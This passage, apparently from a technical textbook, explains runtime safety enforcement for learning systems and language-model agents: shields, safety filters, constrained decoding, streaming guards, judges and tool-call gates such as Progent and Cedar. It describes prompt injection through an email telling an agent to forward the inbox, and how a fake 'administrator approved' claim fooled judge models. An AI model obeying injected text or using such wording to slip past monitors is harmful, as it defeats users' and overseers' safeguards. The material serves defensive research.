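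Another test limited the acceleration on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter capped the command, which always stayed within these limits, but the measured acceleration exceeded them by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than those in the filter's model. Keeping a command within limits therefore does not guarantee that its effect stays within them, even when the action is a single number.

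### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues divide methods for enforcing safety on a learning system into three types. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the proposed one, such as a fixed emergency stop or a random choice from the safe set. *Projection* selects the safe action nearest to the proposed one. *Masking* prevents the learner from choosing an unsafe action, as a pre-shield does with a finite list of actions.

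Masking is harder with a continuous range, because there is no list to shorten. Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the whole range of possible actions into the safe part. Suppose the vehicle at 8 metres can travel at any speed from −5 to 5, where negative speeds mean reverse. The safe speeds run from −5 to 1. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it can use only −1 to 1 and has to give up fast reversing, which is perfectly safe. The three types then treat the same proposals as follows:

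| Method | Proposed speed of 3 | Proposed speed of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a stop | 0 | 0.5 |
| Projection | 1 | 0.5 |
| Masking by compression | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Masking changes proposed actions even when they are already safe. A learner trained with the mask can adapt to this, but it would be strange to add a mask to a controller already trained without one.

The methods also affect which actions a learner tries. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set, so the learner tries boundary actions disproportionately often. Random replacement spreads the substituted actions evenly over the safe set, and masking preserves the learner's own pattern of exploration.

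Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three prevented every violation. Replacement, the simplest, gave the best results on average across five learning algorithms, and a penalty for proposing unsafe actions improved training further. Two small benchmarks are not enough to establish which method is best in general, but they show that the smallest correction is not always the most useful for a system that is still learning. Replacement may also be the only option when there is too little time to calculate the whole safe set, because it can use a ready-made emergency controller.

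### What the guarantee requires

The calculation for the vehicle relied on the equation dx/dt = u. Suppose the track slopes slightly, so that the vehicle can also drift by up to 0.2 metres per second in either direction. The filter must now allow for the worst case:

$$u \le a(10-x) - 0.2$$

At 8 metres the limit falls from 1 to 0.8. At 10 metres it is −0.2, so doing nothing would violate the limit, and the vehicle has to drive backwards to stay where it is.

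Schneider's monitors only have to halt a program, but an aircraft with no new input keeps flying towards the restricted airspace. Physical systems therefore need a fallback that actively keeps them safe, and sometimes none exists. For example, if the vehicle on the slope could not reverse, no choice of speed would guarantee that it stayed below 10 metres forever.

The filter also needs a bound on the disturbance. Hsu and colleagues distinguish *robust* guarantees, which hold for every disturbance within a stated bound, from *probabilistic* ones, which allow a small chance of failure even when every assumption is correct. They consider probabilistic guarantees acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about their use in cars, where the rare events that a statistical assessment misses may be the ones that kill people. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that, in practice, the filter needs an up-to-date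 estimate of the current state and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

Designers often lack an accurate model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to estimate a range for each unknown probability. Its shield protects against the worst case within those ranges, so the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the estimates. In the paper's experiments, shields built on single best estimates could violate the safety requirement. Feng and colleagues handle a train whose actual acceleration differs from the commanded one by an unknown amount. Their shield starts with cautious bounds on that difference and permits more actions as measurements narrow the bounds.

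A neural network can also learn the whole model, but the guarantee becomes weaker. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, simulate possible futures in such a model and switch to a backup policy if too many of them are unsafe. They note that in all but the simplest settings the backup must also be learned, so switching to it is safe only after it has been trained successfully. Without extra penalties, results varied widely. They attribute this to the main policy repeatedly heading for the shortest route through an unsafe area while the backup keeps braking, so the system makes no progress.

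### Guaranteeing that a safe action exists

A filter can recognise every unsafe action and still fail, if it reaches a state in which all of them are unsafe. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by construction, but only for finite sets of states and actions. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to continuous ones. They call a shield *proper* if it can always return an action that satisfies the rules φ, whatever the current observation o and the shield's record of the past h:

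$$\forall o\; \forall h\; \exists a:\; \varphi(a,o,h)$$

Logicians call this property *realizability*. Software checks for it before deployment, and if the check fails, the designer has to change the rules or the system.

The main test used a simulated robot that crosses an unfamiliar area using laser distance sensors. At each step it chooses how far to turn and how far to move. The collision rules forbid a turn when an obstacle is too close on one side, and forbid moving further than the free space ahead. A second set of rules stops the robot from going round in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place.

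This second set of rules needs a definition of "the same action". Two real numbers are almost never exactly equal, so Kim and colleagues divided the range of actions into cells and treated all actions in a cell as one. They then ran 500 test episodes for each of several settings and counted those in which the shield found no permitted action:

| Recent steps remembered | 3 cells | 5 cells | 30 cells |
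|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

With only three cells, quite different movements count as the same action, and the robot soon runs out of permitted ones. Finer cells solve most of the problem. But the realizability check found that even with 30 cells and 100 remembered steps, some situations have no permitted action. The bottom right corner shows zero only because none of these situations occurred in the 500 episodes.

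For the remaining experiments, Kim and colleagues used a setting that had passed the check. Four trained robots had collided in 1 to 4% of runs without a shield, and the collision rules reduced this to zero. A fifth robot, which they had deprived of its sensor data to make it dangerous, shows more clearly what each part of the shield contributes:

| Shield on the robot without sensor data | Reached the target | Collided |
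|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 47% | 1% |
| The same, with the safe action nearest to the proposal | 69% | 1% |

With the collision rules alone, many runs that would have ended in a crash instead ended with the robot moving back and forth until time ran out. Choosing the nearest safe turn (projection), rather than any safe action, raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. Projection had no such advantage in Krasowski's benchmarks, but those measured how well a system learns under a filter, whereas this robot had already finished training.

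The remaining collisions happened because the shield's own sensors covered only some directions, and Kim and colleagues say more sensors would prevent them. They also say the shield cannot yet run in real time. If a vehicle keeps moving while the computer works, that delay makes each action last longer.

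## Actions as open-ended text

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so the set of possible actions at each step is finite. But the number of possible texts is practically unlimited, and texts have no natural order or measure of distance between them. An enforcer could treat the action as the next token, the complete output, or whatever a person or machine does because of the output, such as turning the wheel after an assistant in a car writes "Steer left".

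### Enforcing a grammar one token at a time

*Constrained decoding* enforces a rule while the model is writing. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the permitted ones. Most systems use it to guarantee a format, but some, such as Agent-C, use it to enforce rules about the order of tool calls.

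Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, state the ideal rule exactly. Let w be the tokens so far, v a candidate for the next token, and L the set of texts that a grammar permits. The software should allow v exactly when

$$\exists u:\; \text{text}(w\,v\,u) \in L$$

where u is any sequence of further tokens. This makes constrained decoding a pre-shield over the vocabulary.

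One of their grammars permits sums such as 1+2 and (1+2)+3. After "1", the software allows "+", because the text could become 1+2, but removes ")", because no bracket is open. After "(1", it allows ")". The model can stop only when the text so far is a complete sum.

Fast implementations are hard to get right because tokens do not always match the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain the whole word `true`, only `tru`, or two closing brackets. Bhat and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify one algorithm and found that its published version could let a model stop partway through a symbol. Their proof for the corrected version assumes that extra spacing never changes a text's structure, so it may not apply to languages such as Python, where indentation matters.

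Even a perfect implementation guarantees only the form of the text. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking does not guarantee that the model will finish or that its output will be correct. If a grammar requires only that a field called "city" contain a string, the model can put a password there.

Some rules about content do fit into a grammar, including the company's £5,000 limit. Suppose the grammar permits only whole amounts up to 5,000, each digit is one token, and the model starts to write 6200. The prefixes 6, 62 and 620 are all acceptable, since £620 is a permitted payment. After 620, the software rules out every digit as the next token, which leaves only the closing bracket. The agent then pays £620 on a £6,200 invoice, which obeys the rule but isn't a payment anyone asked for.

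Masking can also make such outputs much more common than they would otherwise be. Suppose that without a mask the model starts a payment 60% of the time and asks an employee for approval the other 40%. When it starts a payment, it writes 6200 in 99% of cases and 620 in 1%. If the company discarded every forbidden output and kept the rest, payments of £620 would make up

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4} \approx 1.5\%$$

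of what remained. With the mask they make up 60%, because the mask does nothing until the model has already written 620. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two distributions can differ in this way. The cause, as *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, is that the mask checks whether a valid ending exists and ignores how likely the model is to write it. *GrammarRL* trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs. For the payment limit there is a simpler solution, which is to wait for the finished call and block it.

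### Checking text before it is complete

A grammar gives an exact test of whether a prefix can still become permitted text. No such test exists for harmful content, so developers use classifiers. A *streaming guard* is a classifier that checks a response while the model is still writing it.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that blocks the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, although the text is about preventing overdoses. A guard can also miss harmful instructions because they consist entirely of ordinary words. The paper's own guard adds a second stage, which runs when the token-level check flags the text. This stage predicts how the text will continue and judges the whole, and the system blocks only if both stages find the text unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the original guard wrongly stopped 28.4% on average and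 the two-stage version 7.2%. A larger version of the original guard, with no prediction stage, averaged 11.4%, so using a bigger classifier can achieve much of the same improvement.

Text meant for a reader commits when the reader can see it. In *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a buffer holds back each sentence until a guard has checked the response up to that point. The model writes the next sentence during the check, which hides most of the delay. The average response in the tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds, but the buffer added 36 at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second.

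Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. The token-level guard in the same tests caught about 70% and wrongly flagged about 9% on average. The two guards were also trained differently, so these results do not show that sentences are a better unit than tokens. On one benchmark, SentGuard caught 61% of unsafe responses within two sentences when Yu and colleagues trained it only on complete responses, and 89% when they added partial responses to the training data.

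More frequent checks also give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. Evaluations normally count a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any time, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) does. Suppose that each check of a harmless response has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With 16 checks, one per sentence, the guard stops 1.6% of harmless responses. With 160 checks, one per token, it stops 15%. In practice, successive checks read almost the same text, so their errors are not independent and the increase is smaller. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reduces false alarms by stopping a response only after the guard flags k tokens as harmful. Raising k reduces false alarms further but lets more harmful text through before the guard stops the response.

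### Judging text by its consequences

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that enforcers should predict the consequences of a text. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a safety filter that uses a small language model as both its monitor and its fallback policy.

They distinguish the agent's action, which is a sequence of tokens, from the *physical action* that changes the world. An *action map* connects the two:

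$$f: S \times A \to U$$

Here S is the set of world states, A the set of token sequences up to some maximum length, and U the set of physical actions. For a car, the map might turn the text "steer left" into a steering rate of −1 radian per second. The map takes the state as well as the text because the same text can have different effects in different states. On a web page, for example, the answer "1" clicks whichever element currently has that number.

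Pandya and colleagues define failure in terms of outcomes. A function ℓ(s) measures how far state s is from failure, and is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart. The *safety value* of a situation z, which summarises what the agent has recently observed and done, is the best worst moment that any behaviour π can achieve:

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

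If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. To judge a particular output a, ReGuard estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent outputs a now and acts as safely as possible afterward.

Suppose an account holds £900 and must never fall below £500. The agent can buy a £300 item or take out a £150-a-month subscription with a minimum term of three months.

| Agent's output | Margin after month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Q |
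|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the item | £100 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Subscribe | £250 | £100 | −£50 | −£50 |

After one month the subscription looks safer. Q is negative because the agent can no longer stop the third payment. ReGuard allows an output if its estimate of Q is positive, and otherwise writes a replacement.

The world does not change until ReGuard's text is complete, so during training only the token that ends the text receives the safety margin of the new state. Earlier tokens keep the margin of the previous state.

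### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at constant speed past two obstacles. Every half second a model reads a description of the car's position and answers with a letter for right, straight or left. Each system in this table chose all the steering actions itself:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
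| Model trained one step at a time to match that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained one step at a time on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The fourth row is the realistic one-step baseline, since a developer would not normally have a perfect controller to copy. But the second row shows that one-step training can work well if its labels account for later consequences. The language model that supplied the fourth row's labels could not predict those consequences reliably. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its result cannot be used to predict how current models would drive.

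ReGuard's monitor passed 99% of safe actions, meaning those from which its fallback could recover, but flagged only 56% of unsafe ones. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover.

They then let other models drive and used ReGuard only to override them. For comparison, they trained a monitor that stops when it predicts that the next action will cause a crash. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, which is not an option for a real car about to hit something. With it, the cars reached their goal no more often than with no guardrail. Giving this monitor a good fallback policy barely helped, because by the time it predicted a crash on the next step, it was usually too late to steer away.

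In the shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to keep the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 carts, as did GPT-4o with no special training. The small model ReGuard was built from succeeded with 5. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

Both tests show that a model can learn about consequences from written descriptions, but they hardly test open-ended output because each answer was a single token, either a letter or the number of a page element. In a third experiment, ReGuard wrote up to 50 tokens of advice to a driver played by another language model. ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering choice, so its task was to persuade the driver. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise chose a different action.

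| Advice | Reached goal, ordinary driver | Reached goal, driver who needs urgency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| ReGuard, only when it predicts danger | 64.2% | 41.6% |
| Untrained model, at every step | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 53.3% |

Here the driver is the action map. The same calm sentence leads one driver to turn left and the other to do something else, so inspecting the text alone cannot establish whether it is safe. For the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. Its definition of failure does not discourage exaggeration, because the margin measures only the distance to obstacles and road edges.

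ReGuard needs a simulator that can reliably classify each outcome as safe or unsafe. A few equations are enough for the car, but for an agent that writes to customers, someone would have to simulate the customers. Pandya and colleagues describe this as an open problem in many areas where people use agents. They also do not formally guarantee safety, and each trained guardrail enforces one fixed definition of failure.

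### What distance measures

ReGuard measures its margin in metres or dollars. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, instead apply a barrier filter to the internal state of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In their mathematical model, each token is a point on a curved surface that moves as it passes through the network's layers. The filter changes the numbers that represent the first token in order to influence the last one. A toxicity classifier gives the last token's position a score c, and the distance from the boundary is

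$$h = \gamma - c$$

where γ is the highest acceptable score. An ordinary barrier function lets h get arbitrarily close to zero. Singh and colleagues add a minimum margin ε and a penalty, log(h/(h − ε)), that grows without limit as h falls towards ε.

One test of the filter used a network with two tokens that move around a circle. The toxicity score depends only on the angle between the second token and a chosen safe direction, and reaches the threshold of 0.5 at 60 degrees. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.080 (about 55 degrees from the safe direction) with an ordinary barrier filter and 0.340 (about 33 degrees) with the new one.

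No trial crossed the boundary, but 1.3% breached the 0.1 margin the filter was supposed to maintain. Singh and colleagues consider it a plausible cause that the simulation made corrections at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous correction. The vehicle that holds its speed for too long has the same problem. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

| System | What the distance measures | What happens at zero |
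|---|---|---|
| ReGuard, driving | Metres to the nearest obstacle or road edge | The car hits something or leaves the road |
| ReGuard, shopping | Dollars left in the budget | The cart reaches the budget |
| Filter on the transformer's state | Gap between a toxicity score and its threshold | The classifier's verdict changes |

The last distance is only as accurate as the classifier. If the classifier gives a toxic text a low score, the filter treats that text as very safe. ReGuard's margins describe real outcomes, at least in the simulator, but at run time ReGuard has to rely on a learned prediction of them.

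Neither method gives a useful measure of the distance between two texts. "Send it to Anna" and "Send it to Anne" differ by one letter, but a medical record could go to a different person depending on which one the agent writes. An enforcer therefore cannot replace a forbidden message with the nearest permitted one, as a safety filter does with a forbidden speed.

### Judges of meaning

Many rules have neither a simulator nor a grammar. One policy in Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* forbids an assistant from emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Ordinary software can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal data requires a *judge*, a model or classifier that scores the message. The gate blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold θ.

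The judge's *miss rate* is the share of violations that it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of permitted actions that it stops. Lowering θ reduces the miss rate and raises the false-block rate. Ray shows that the information available to a judge sets a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate, which no rule or combination of judges using the same information can beat.

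More information can help, however. Ray built 123 pairs of tool calls, with the same call and the same instruction in both versions. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, and in the other it came from untrusted data that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the call cannot do better than chance. When given the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in almost every pair, scoring 0.967, where 0.5 is chance. A model with 3 billion parameters scored only 0.561. The call alone is too small a unit for enforcing this rule, because whether it is a violation depends on where the instruction came from.

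Ray's largest comparison covered 23 judges and 132 instruction strings from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The violations were 35 goals that an attacker might plant, and the permitted cases were 97 ordinary user tasks. Each string described a task but did not include the tool calls or earlier events that a deployed gate could examine. The probability that a judge scored a random violation higher than a random permitted task ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better.

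Ray then tried to choose thresholds that would keep the miss rate below a target. The method takes n known violations, ranks them by score, and sets θ at the score in position

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\tau \rfloor$$

from the bottom, where τ is the target miss rate. If k is zero, the gate must block everything. Half of the 35 violations were available for each calibration, so n was 17 or 18. At a 5% target, 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. **Every one of the 23 judges therefore blocked every instruction.** This result reflects the shortage of examples, since even an excellent judge would need at least 19 violations to avoid it.

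With a target of missing at most 10% of violations, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of permitted tasks. With a 20% target, it missed about 14%, but the statistical upper bound was 26%, too high to confirm that it met the target.

Calibration also depends on future violations resembling the examples. When Ray added 16 tokens claiming that an administrator had approved the request, Gemma's miss rate at a fixed threshold rose from 23% to 80%. The miss rate clearly increased for eight of the 11 judges in this test.

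### How misses add up

An agent may take hundreds of steps in one run, and a single missed violation can be enough to cause harm. Let q be the probability that a step proposes a violation, b the judge's miss rate and H the number of steps. A violation gets through on any one step with probability qb, so the probability that at least one gets through is

$$R = 1 - (1 - qb)^H$$

With 2% of steps violating and a 5% miss rate, qb is 0.001:

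| Steps | Chance of at least one missed violation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

To keep the risk at 5% over 1,000 steps, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.26%.

The formula assumes that violations and the judge's errors occur independently from step to step, with constant probabilities, and that blocking one proposal does not change later ones. But a judge that misses a particular kind of violation once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, it misses every violation in 5% of runs and none in the rest. The risk is then 4.3% over 100 steps and never exceeds 5%. An attacker can raise the risk by looking for wording that the judge consistently misses.

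Ray's guarantee holds whether or not errors are independent. It sets the target for each step by dividing the acceptable risk for the whole run by the number of steps, so a 5% risk over 100 steps gives a target of 0.05%. By the rule above, the gate then needs at least 1,999 examples of violations to avoid blocking everything. Ray also describes a way to calibrate on whole runs, which removes the division by the number of steps. This requires recorded runs that are representative of future ones, which is harder to arrange than a representative set of single actions.

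H is the number of checks, so its value depends on what the designer treats as one action. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails of ten sentences each, and 2% of the emails contain one sentence with personal data. If the gate checks whole emails, H is 100 and q is 2%. If it checks each sentence, H is 1,000 and q is 0.2%. With a 5% miss rate, the risk of missing at least one violation is 9.5% either way, so dividing the text more finely does not by itself increase the risk.

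But a single sentence usually gives the judge less evidence. If the miss rate rises to 20% as a result, the risk rises to 33%. Splitting the text into sentences can also hide a violation completely. If one sentence names a patient and the next gives a diagnosis, a judge that reads each sentence alone may correctly pass both. SentGuard rereads the text from the beginning at each check, so the judge sees both sentences together, but every extra check is another chance to block a harmless email.

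## Actions as tool calls with arguments

An assistant with only two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, can still take infinitely many actions, because the arguments can vary without limit. Ray defines this set of actions exactly. Let Σ be the finite set of tools, ar(σ) the number of arguments that tool σ takes, and D the set of possible argument values. Then the set of actions is

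$$A = \bigcup_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \{\sigma\} \times D^{\mathrm{ar}(\sigma)}$$

If D is infinite and at least one tool takes an argument, then A is infinite too. An enforcer therefore cannot store a verdict for every call in the way that a shield stores one for every setting of a valve. But unlike free text, a call has labelled parts, so a rule can pick out an argument such as the amount and compare it with a number.

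### Three policies and the memory they need

Ray uses three policies for this assistant: the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, the daily cap c on transfers to any one recipient, and a rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

| Policy | What the gate remembers | What it checks in the current call |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Nothing from earlier calls | Whether the recipient is on the list, and whether the body contains personal data |
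| Daily cap | A total for each recipient and day | Recipient, amount and day |
| Revoked access | One yes-or-no flag | Whether the call sends anything |

The daily cap needs the most memory. If $s_{k,w}$ is the total already sent to recipient k on day w, the gate allows a transfer of v when

$$s_{k,w} + v \le c$$

and then adds v to the total. Since there is no limit on the number of recipients, no finite automaton can hold all the possible totals, but at any moment the gate stores only those for recipients the agent has already paid. Each new day starts a new total at zero, so the gate never has to reset one. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied its own could start a new total at any time.

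Even with a trusted clock, an agent can transfer the full cap just before midnight and again just after. A sliding window prevents this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a rule, which permits at most two operations of a device within any six hours. The gate then has to store the times of recent calls as well as their number.

Other rules need a stored value. To enforce "only the person who logged in may open the file", the gate saves that person's name and compares it with the name in each later request. Ray's gates therefore run on a finite-state machine with a fixed number of registers for saved values and counters attached to keys such as a recipient and a day.

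### What a gate can enforce

Suppose every effect is irreversible, so a gate must decide on each call before it runs. Suppose also the gate can get correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message contains personal data. (Real judges make errors on that question.) Ray then requires precise enforcement, which means the gate must never let a violation through and must pass every call of a permitted run immediately and unchanged.

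Ray proves that a gate can do this for a policy P exactly when

1. P is a safety property, and
2. the gate's state machine can recognise the *good prefixes* of P, which are the finite sequences of calls that can still continue into a permitted run.

The only other requirement is that P permits at least one run.

These conditions are sufficient because the gate can run the state machine alongside the agent. When the agent proposes a call, the gate computes the state it would lead to. If the resulting sequence is still a good prefix, the gate allows the call and moves to that state. Otherwise it refuses the call and stays in its current state, since a refused call has no effect.

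To show that P must be a safety property, suppose it is not. Then some forbidden run x has no irreparable prefix, so every prefix of x can be extended to a permitted run. Let the agent propose the calls of x in order. The first call begins some permitted run, so the gate has to allow it. The first two calls also begin a permitted run, so the gate has to allow the second, and so on. The gate therefore allows every call in x, even though the policy forbids x.

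The second condition follows because a working gate allows every call in a finite sequence exactly when the sequence is a good prefix. The gate's state machine therefore recognises the good prefixes.

Ray's gate, like Schneider's halting monitors, can enforce only safety properties. The gate can refuse one call and let the agent continue, but this does not let it enforce any other policies. Ray shows that deciding at random or substituting one call for another does not help either, although a good substitute can be more useful to the agent than a refusal.

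### "Every payment is eventually confirmed"

Ray's example of a policy that no gate can enforce is that every `pay` must have a later `confirm`. A payment without a confirmation is not yet an irreparable violation, because the confirmation could still come. An edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding the payment back, as it held back `remove` in the warehouse:

| Agent proposes | Gate that allows `pay` | Gate that blocks `pay` | Edit automaton |
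|---|---|---|---|
| `pay`, `confirm` | Both go through | Wrongly blocks a permitted payment | Holds `pay`, then releases both |
| `pay`, but never `confirm` | Violation | No payment | No payment |

Each gate gives the wrong result in one of the two rows. The edit automaton gets both right by waiting, but Ray points out that this works only if the monitor can delay the action and release it later. If `confirm` is a manager's approval, the delay may be harmless. If `confirm` needs the receipt number that the bank issues after payment, the agent and the monitor wait for each other forever, as in the warehouse when the monitor held back `count`.

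A designer can often replace the policy with a similar safety property. *Agentproof* (2026), which compiles rules about tool names into finite automata, supports rules of the form "if a occurs, b must follow before a recurs". If a is `pay` and b is `confirm`, a gate can enforce the rule by refusing a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first. At most one payment is then unconfirmed at any time, though the agent may never confirm it.

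### Which rules software can check in advance

People who write rules make mistakes, so it is useful to analyse a set of rules before an agent runs under it. For example, a rule that can never block anything probably contains an error.

Ray shows that whether software can always determine if a rule ever blocks a call depends on what the rule's counters can do. If a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero, its rules can simulate any computer program. Ray translates a program into a rule that carries out one step of the program for each call and blocks when the program halts. Software that could always determine whether a rule ever blocks could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. A gate can still enforce such a rule, because it only has to carry out the next step.

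The daily cap is easier to analyse because its totals never fall. If the cap is £5,000, the analysis can treat all totals above £5,000 as the same value, since none of them can return below the cap. For whole pounds, it replaces a total n by

$$\sigma(n) = \min\{n,\; 5001\}$$

which leaves 5,002 possible values. It also needs to consider only one recipient. The rule treats all recipients alike and separately, so if any sequence of calls can exceed the cap for someone, the calls to that person alone can do so. An infinite problem has become a finite search, which Ray proves needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

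This works only if each total is compared with a fixed number. A rule that compares two totals, such as "never pay Anna more than Ben", is outside the class Ray analyses, because the difference between two rising totals can fall. A cap that subtracts refunds is also outside this class.

| What the rule language allows | Can software always determine whether a rule ever blocks? |
|---|---|
| Conditions on a single call, in a language designed for analysis | Yes |
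| Rising totals, each compared with a fixed number | Yes |
| Two counters that can also fall and be compared with zero | No |
| Arbitrary program code | No |

AgentSpec, Progent and Cedar take different positions on this trade-off between what a rule can express and what software can prove about it.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and one or more enforcements. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might also know other people called Bob. The rule works as follows:

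1. **Trigger.** The agent proposes a `Transfer`. Rules can also respond to a change in the environment or to the agent finishing its task.
2. **Check.** A Python function tests whether the recipient is a family member. Such functions can read the user's request, the run so far and the proposed action.
3. **Enforce.** If the recipient is not a family member, the agent pauses and the user decides whether to proceed. A rule can instead stop the agent, perform a predefined action or have the language model reconsider.

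If no rule applies, the action goes ahead. The designer therefore has to anticipate each kind of dangerous call.

Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent on 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories the rules flagged none of the 58 programs, because the agent had not written the bug that the request asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those run. Among the other categories, the rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, where they flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

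The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the test shows that AgentSpec can express rules against known dangers, not that it catches new ones. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

With handwritten rules, a simulated household robot carried out no hazardous instructions in any of ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Checking the rules took about 1 millisecond for the robot and 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose average run lasted 25 seconds.

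### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from the opposite default, which is to block any call that no rule allows. Each rule names one tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and sets conditions on the arguments. When the agent proposes a call, Progent

1. collects the rules for that tool,
2. tests the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules,
3. applies the first rule whose conditions the arguments meet, and
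4. blocks the call if there is no such rule.

When a rule blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message explaining the refusal. Shi and colleagues return the message by default so that the agent can try something else.

A fixed policy would have to suit every task, so Progent has a language model write one for each request and update it as the agent learns more. For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, so the language model proposes permission to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that recipient. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`.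 The agent follows it by calling `send_email`, but no rule allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call.

The attacker's text could also influence the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, checks this condition. A change that restricts Slack posts to one recipient passes, but one that adds `send_email` fails and needs approval, so injected text cannot silently give the agent new permissions.

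Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the results measure how well a language model writes policies and do not test the guarantee that expansions need real approval. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of the policies reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them would take little of a user's time.

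Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. A solver can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but the old one may already allow too much.

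Progent's conditions check only the arguments of the current call. To enforce the daily cap, something would have to update the policy after every transfer to lower the amount still available.

### Cedar

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about who may do what. AWS uses it in AgentCore, a service for running agents, where a gateway stands between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the gateway treats a call:

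1. It turns the call into a Cedar request. For a refund of $450, AWS gives an example in which the tool's name becomes the action, the arguments become the context, and the user becomes the *principal*, the party making the request.
2. It evaluates all the policies against the request.
3. It allows the call if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does. The order of the policies makes no difference.

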